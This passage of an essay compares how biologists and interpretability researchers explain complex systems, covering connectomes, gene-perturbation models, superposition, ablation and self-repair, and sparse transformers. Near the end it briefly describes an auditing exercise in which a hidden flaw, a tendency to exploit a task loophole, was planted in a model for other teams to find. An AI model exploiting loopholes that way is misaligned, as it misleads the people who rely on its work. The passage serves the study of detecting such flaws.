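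This result is better than the lobster simulations might have suggested, since connection strengths in those simulations could vary enormously. A feeding reflex may depend mainly on which neurons connect to which, while the exact rhythm of a stomach depends on finer balances. If so, the success will not extend to every behaviour.

Researchers can also fill in missing values by guessing what a circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fixed a model network's connections to match the wiring diagram, then trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses until it could detect motion. The trained network predicted how real neurons respond. The assumed task acted as a partial specification, which the neuroscience methods lacked when Jonas and Kording applied them to the chip. Researchers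 would have no such training target for a part of the brain whose task is unknown.

The same map can also suggest opposite conclusions about how a brain works. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* cites studies that found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's network, which could let signals spread through the whole brain. The paper's own analysis, which assumes simple dynamics, finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect the rest when stimulated. If that is right, the fly's brain is closer to nearly decomposable than its wiring diagram suggests. The paper acknowledges that determining how far signals spread requires experiments that disturb neurons.

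For the worm, a similar analysis found several circuits that were already known, and other researchers have used the wiring to constrain models that they then fitted to recorded brain activity. But the wiring diagram doesn't show the chemical signals that worm neurons send to cells they have no synapse with. The diagrams have mostly helped researchers predict particular responses and choose which neurons to test next. This helps narrow down a fault, but neither diagram by itself shows the procedure the animal follows.

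### Predicting what a changed gene will do

Other researchers train models on data instead of specifying the mechanism. Instruments can now count the RNA from thousands of genes in individual cells. Several groups have trained foundation models, which are large neural networks meant for many purposes, on such counts from millions of cells. They hoped the networks would learn how genes affect one another and could then predict the results of experiments nobody had done.

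Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. Their first test used human cancer cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models could learn from all the single changes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The main competitor was a formula that uses no data on pairs:

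predicted y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y is the logarithm of a gene's activity and y₀ is its value in untreated cells. If raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and raising B quadruples it, the formula predicts an eightfold rise for both together. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying effects, so this is the rule that biologists use to define genetic interactions in yeast.

All seven networks had larger errors than the formula. One reason is that most effects combine simply. Across 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 departures from the formula out of 124,000 possible, or about 4 per cent. This fits the yeast map, in which most pairs of genes also behaved roughly as multiplication predicts.

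The formula cannot predict the remaining 4 per cent, so a network could still have been useful if it had found them. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. That baseline can find some interactions, because when two genes have strong effects separately, predicting no effect from the pair amounts to predicting that they interfere. For most genes, three of the networks gave the same prediction whichever gene the researchers had altered.

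The second test measured how well the models predicted the effect of altering genes that were never altered in their training data. No deep network consistently beat a linear model, or even the average effect of the alterations in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from genetic changes in a different type of cell. Data from undisturbed cells helped much less. Wang and Kording's work on the 6502 is consistent with this, because their network also learned from the effects of forcing transistors to change.

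The comparison covered four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, so the models might do better on other data. *Systema* extended the test to ten datasets and again found that predicting average effects worked about as well as established methods. The main challenge to these findings concerns how researchers score predictions. As an invented example, suppose every disruption slows growth and lowers the activity of the same 100 genes, and each also changes five genes of its own. A model that always predicts the average gets 100 of 105 changes right but misses everything that distinguishes one disruption from another. A network that predicts some of the five might do worse on a score for overall error but better on a score for specific effects.

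Benchmarks from 2026 reflect this disagreement. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple baselines match or beat complex models in some settings, while scores designed for specific responses can reveal advantages of deep learning. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, report that the ranking also depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* supports the claim in its title with results from four datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". The newer results make the 2025 verdict less general, but they don't show that the larger networks are consistently better.

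Even good forecasts would not necessarily help with debugging, which means working backwards from a changed cell to what changed it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test of this reverse problem in which three models built for forward prediction, including two that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, identified the altered gene little better than chance. The test used types of cell that were not in the models' training data. If many disruptions produce nearly the same general response, a model can predict that response accurately without being able to identify the gene that caused it.

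### Designing and finding parts before explaining them

Genome language models learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. The model receives part of a sequence and learns to predict the next letter. Organisms with badly broken sequences tend to leave no descendants, so the DNA in databases contains information about what works. The model can use that information to generate new sequences. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect *E. coli*, then synthesised the designs, and some produced working viruses.

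The researchers based the designs on ΦX174, a well-studied virus that has only eleven genes and relies on its host for most of its machinery, so this is far from designing a cell. It is still a considerable advance in making working biological parts. Most of the designs failed, and the researchers needed laboratory tests to find the ones that worked. A working design comes without an explanation of why it works, so its makers may have to study it with the same knockouts and measurements that biologists use on natural viruses.

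AI systems can also find natural parts faster than biologists can explain them. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an enzyme system resembling the bacterial defence system CRISPR. Its AI agents had noticed a strange stretch of DNA in viral genomes (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October and that a Copenhagen researcher disputed the credit, saying the finding matched work his team had shared with Claude.

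The resemblance to CRISPR gives biologists a starting point, but several essential proteins in the minimal cell resemble enzymes but have lost the parts that make those enzymes work. Biologists described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show until 2007 that these sequences help bacteria resist viruses.

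## What carries over to trained neural networks

Engineers now also make systems whose inner workings nobody planned. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, known as neurons after the cells in brains. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. People decide how many units a network has, how they connect and what examples the network trains on, but they do not choose the weights. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, training works roughly like this:

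1. The weights start at random values. The network receives a piece of text and predicts the next word.
2. The training program measures the error of the prediction.
3. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have reduced the error.
4. It changes all the weights slightly in the helpful direction and moves on to another piece of text.

These steps don't favour mechanisms that people can understand. As in natural selection, only the results matter, and each version of the network is a small modification of the one before. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his co-founder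 Chris Olah likes to say such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Training differs from evolution in ways that limit the comparison. Mutations occur whether or not they help, whereas the training program calculates a useful change for every weight at once. Training also has no breeding population, and population size helps to determine how much useless machinery a species accumulates. Tangled mechanisms that are common in cells may therefore be rare in networks or arise for other reasons, so researchers have to look for each one directly in networks. This is the work of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

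Networks may be easier to study than chips in one respect. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's essay about large language models (LLMs), argues that chip designers deliberately isolate transistors from software so that each can change independently. Nobody should therefore expect a transistor's activity to track the picture on the screen. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together toward one result, which may tie its internal activity more closely to what it is processing. The essay offers this explanation as a guess, but researchers have found neurons in networks that respond to recognisable things, and they can steer the output by changing those neurons' activity, which goes beyond what Jonas and Kording achieved with the 6502. Some of the contrast may instead arise because a processor has to run any program, while a trained network does only what its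 weights encode.

### Several concepts in one neuron

Early work on networks that recognise images found neurons that respond to one thing, such as a wheel or a car. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Changing one can disturb many things at once, much as changing a pleiotropic gene does.

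The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern of activity across several neurons, instead of giving each concept its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand fully. One network had to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

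A simplified version shows why rarity matters. Suppose five concepts, A to E, are represented by arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon in order. To read off a concept, the network measures how far its activity points along that concept's arrow. An active concept therefore also adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each concept 72 degrees away, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the reading of each concept 144 degrees away. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero removes this interference, as long as only one concept is active.

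| Active concepts | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A and B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A and C** | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reads out two neighbouring concepts correctly when both are active. But if A and C are active, it reads out B, which is absent, and misses A and C. Two or more concepts coincide about 8 per cent of the time if each is active a tenth of the time, but only about 0.1 per cent if each is active a hundredth of the time. Errors that rare are worth accepting to store three extra concepts. The arrangement also produces polysemantic neurons. If A points along the horizontal axis, a neuron that measures horizontal position responds strongly to A and weakly to both B and E.

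Superposition saves space, whereas proteins usually acquire second functions for other reasons. If each concept has its own direction, researchers can look for the directions instead of trying to interpret single neurons, a remedy that biologists do not have. They usually train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a candidate concept, or feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

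The toy networks show that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations", according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. In large language models it is still a hypothesis, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not confirm it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for some of the evidence. A neuron that responds to both a river bank and a bank that lends money may be responding to the word "bank", before the model has distinguished the two meanings. By that paper's measure, most neurons shared between two senses of a word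 respond to the word in this way.

### Removing part of a network

Researchers ablate a component, by switching it off or replacing its output, to find out what it does, much as biologists knock out a gene. Most language models are transformers, in which every component reads from a shared running total and adds its own output to it. Attention heads move information between words, and layers of neurons transform the information at each word. The model uses the final total to compute a score for every possible next word. Because that total is a sum of the components' outputs, researchers can calculate how much of a score came directly from one component, then compare that with how far the score falls when they remove the component.

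McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the model's favoured word. Later layers of neurons, which normally lowered that score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and could lead the network to develop backups.

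Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

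Perhaps 30 per cent of the effect involved no backup. Before calculating the scores, a transformer divides the running total by a measure of its size. If that measure is S before a removal and S′ afterwards, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the final division scales up the remaining contributions slightly. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor falls from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half of what the head contributed, even though no other component has changed its output. In a larger model with ten heads removed, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair to larger contributions from the remaining components. The rest came from the final division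 and from components that normally suppress the answer.

One well-studied case looks much more like genes that back each other up. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary", and three of its attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing those too does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the separate effects of all the heads.

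GPT-2 has 144 heads, too many to test in every combination, so Gong and colleagues removed the three known heads first and then each of the other 141 in turn. They ranked the 141 by how much more their removal mattered than it had in the intact model. Biologists used the same approach when they deleted *SCS3* and *YFT2* together and screened the rest of the yeast genome. The ranking placed a known backup above some other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 67 per cent for the best score based on the intact model alone. Like the yeast experiment, the method works only if researchers already know which parts to remove first.

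Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups take over at all. A deletion compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after the damage from one that was pushing against the deleted part all along. They therefore varied the signal from the part gradually, in four models that had to judge whether statements were true. If λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the reversed signal, they found that another component's contribution follows

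E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal and γ is how strongly it responds to it. Take invented values of 1 for own and −3 for γ. In the intact model the component lowers the score by 2, and with the signal gone it raises the score by 1. A deletion experiment would record a rescue, though the component has followed one fixed rule throughout.

Of 81 neurons and similar units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those acted against it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well, whereas a component that responded only to damage would have shown a flat response and then a jump. This is good evidence for the models and task studied, but the rule holds only over the normal range of the signal, and the researchers had picked units with recognisable links to words for truth and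 falsehood. The result may not contradict Gong and colleagues' findings. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the deletion, so it looks dormant in the intact model even though it is already responding to the signal.

"Self-repair" is a misleading name because a network's weights stay the same during an ablation, so all the compensation comes from computations that were already in place. In a damaged cell, by contrast, related genes can become more active and new mutations can spread.

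### Several explanations for one network

Behaviour alone may not reveal a network's mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with loops and the other a simple chain, that respond to an input with identical probabilities after a fixed delay. Repeating that test can never distinguish them. Also recording one internal unit makes the correct answer twenty times more likely than the wrong one after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Counting RNAs solved the a·b·x problem in the same way, by adding an internal measurement.

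Even complete access to a network does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could search it almost exhaustively using two common strategies for explaining networks.

One strategy looks first for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the job without the rest. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that respond to interventions as its steps would. XOR can be computed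 as "either input but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the network's layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. That is encouraging for language models, which do many tasks with the same weights. XOR is also an unusually weak constraint because it has only four possible inputs. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

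Every weight here was known, unlike the connection strengths in a lobster's circuit, but more than one description of what those weights do passed the tests. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, since several may be equally small. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a very different explanation. They suggest also requiring an account of why the omitted parts do not matter. Researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

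Separately trained networks can also reach the same behaviour by different means, as different lobsters seem to. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were always right. To find which units carried the answer, the researchers copied the activity of chosen units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output switched. The smallest set of units that switched the output at least 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differed only in their random starting point also varied. Under a stricter threshold, some needed two attention heads and others three.

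He and colleagues then calculated how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D be the average information per experiment that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. To keep the risk of a false claim below α, a researcher needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D

experiments. With α at 5 per cent and D at 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number is enough. For a claim that some set of three heads carries the answer, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the set's success rate and the required rate, so halving the gap quadruples the work. On language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, they established 220 of 223 such claims by experiment. These are real guarantees, but a guarantee that one set of heads works does not exclude other sets or explain what the heads compute.

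### Leftovers from training

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist at Boston University, has argued that people who want to understand neural networks should study how the networks develop, as biologists study evolution. A structure may have helped early in training and done nothing since, or it may be a by-product of something else. Someone who examines only the finished network could easily invent a purpose for such a structure, the mistake that Boudry and Pigliucci warned about in biology.

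A language model's ability to compensate for lost components may be left over from training. Nobody removes components from a language model in normal use, so McGrath and colleagues saw no benefit in this ability there. They speculated that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, though, there may be no special ability to explain.

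Mechanisms can also change during training while behaviour stays the same, which Green calls diachronic underdetermination. In one language model that He and colleagues followed, the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer grew from two to three and shrank back to two over the second half of training.

Researchers can investigate a network's history much more directly than biologists can investigate evolution, because they can save a copy at every stage and repeat the training with one thing changed. To test whether a structure is a leftover, for example, they could suppress it throughout training in one run and only near the end in another. If only the early suppression harms the finished network, the structure was needed for learning but not for the final task. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, review experiments on how mechanisms form. Finding a leftover mostly shows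 researchers what they can ignore, and they still have to work out how the remaining parts produce the behaviour.

### Training networks to be readable

McGrath and colleagues note that the difficulties of studying neural networks are almost the opposite of those in most sciences. Researchers know every weight exactly, can read every value at once, and can quickly make and repeat any sequence of changes. But the weights have no obvious meaning. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to the 6502 microprocessor, and it was not enough to explain how the chip worked.

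Researchers have still managed to understand some small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A person might add 9 and 5 and then subtract 12. The network learned to treat numbers as rotations, so turning a clock hand by 9 hours and then by 5 leaves it at 2 without any subtraction. Researchers recognised this method only after examining the trained network, because they would not have thought to look for it.

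Researchers can also change the training so that the resulting network is easier to read, which biologists cannot do with evolution. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. This fits the simulations by Clune and colleagues, in which a penalty on connections led evolved networks to form modules.

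One circuit selects the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in a program. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the output. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

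Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 symbols but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a nested list for a flat one if the list was long enough, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. The explanation let the researchers predict a failure nobody had seen, as Zeller requires of a diagnosis in debugging.

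Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. The team spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues hope that small sparse models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, as Alon's motifs recur in gene networks. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with translators between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type, though a similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

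### Tests with a known answer

A method that produces plausible explanations may still be wrong, so researchers need to test it on networks whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool mentioned in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), can make such networks by translating an ordinary program directly into a transformer's weights. However, these networks may lack the tangled structure that makes trained networks hard to understand.

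Trained networks are more realistic, but the correct answers for them are less certain. Gong and colleagues checked their method against the known backup heads in GPT-2. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the method then found the backups no better than chance. This suggests the method was responding to the particular heads removed, not just to the amount of damage. However, earlier researchers had also found those backup heads by ablation, so their results and the method's may share some errors.

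A third option is to plant a fault in a trained model. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise is close to real debugging, but it does not show that the tools were necessary. Amodei and colleagues cite other audits that missed planted mechanisms.

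### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI, and said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps by which one of the company's models produces particular answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. Gao and colleagues point out that the tracing method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to what they do, and that it gives clean circuits only for one prompt at a time.

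Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the opposite case in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of effort have produced little of practical use, and that a system this complex probably has no explanation that is both complete and short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network that accompany particular kinds of behaviour. Their argument is strong against the hope of a complete account but weaker against partial ones, since an account of the bracket circuit, a small part of a model, still predicted a failure in other models.

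Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the best-known interpretability researchers, has moved toward partial and practical goals. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by their results on test tasks where success would bring a real goal closer. They trust these results more than internal measures, such as how closely a method reconstructs a model's activity. *Causality is Key* replies that success on a test task means little unless the method has found something that also matters outside it. Drug development has the same problem, as when IPI-926 worked in mice but failed in patients. Nanda's proposal is still an improvement on internal measures, because trying the method on the real problem can at least reveal that the task was poorly chosen.

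The field had not settled the matter by November 2026. Barez and colleagues list both the practical and the ambitious programmes among six research directions. They think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

Biology is mainly useful here for designing experiments. If deleting an attention head has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the head is useless, as it is with a gene. Biology is a poorer guide to whether people can understand large networks. It gives grounds for pessimism, because some genes of the minimal cell remain unexplained, and for optimism, if Wentworth is right that robust systems have to use understandable structures. But how tangled a cell becomes depends on factors such as the penalty on connections and the size of the population, and developers can change the corresponding conditions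 in training, as Gao and colleagues did.

The better evidence comes from parts of networks that nobody chose for looking simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled individual nonzero weights at random. They removed each weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and both results held on new text.

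In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the weights had a rule that passed. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. But if superposition spreads each concept over many weights, a single weight is the wrong unit for a dense network, and rules for a random sample of features or circuits might pass considerably more often.
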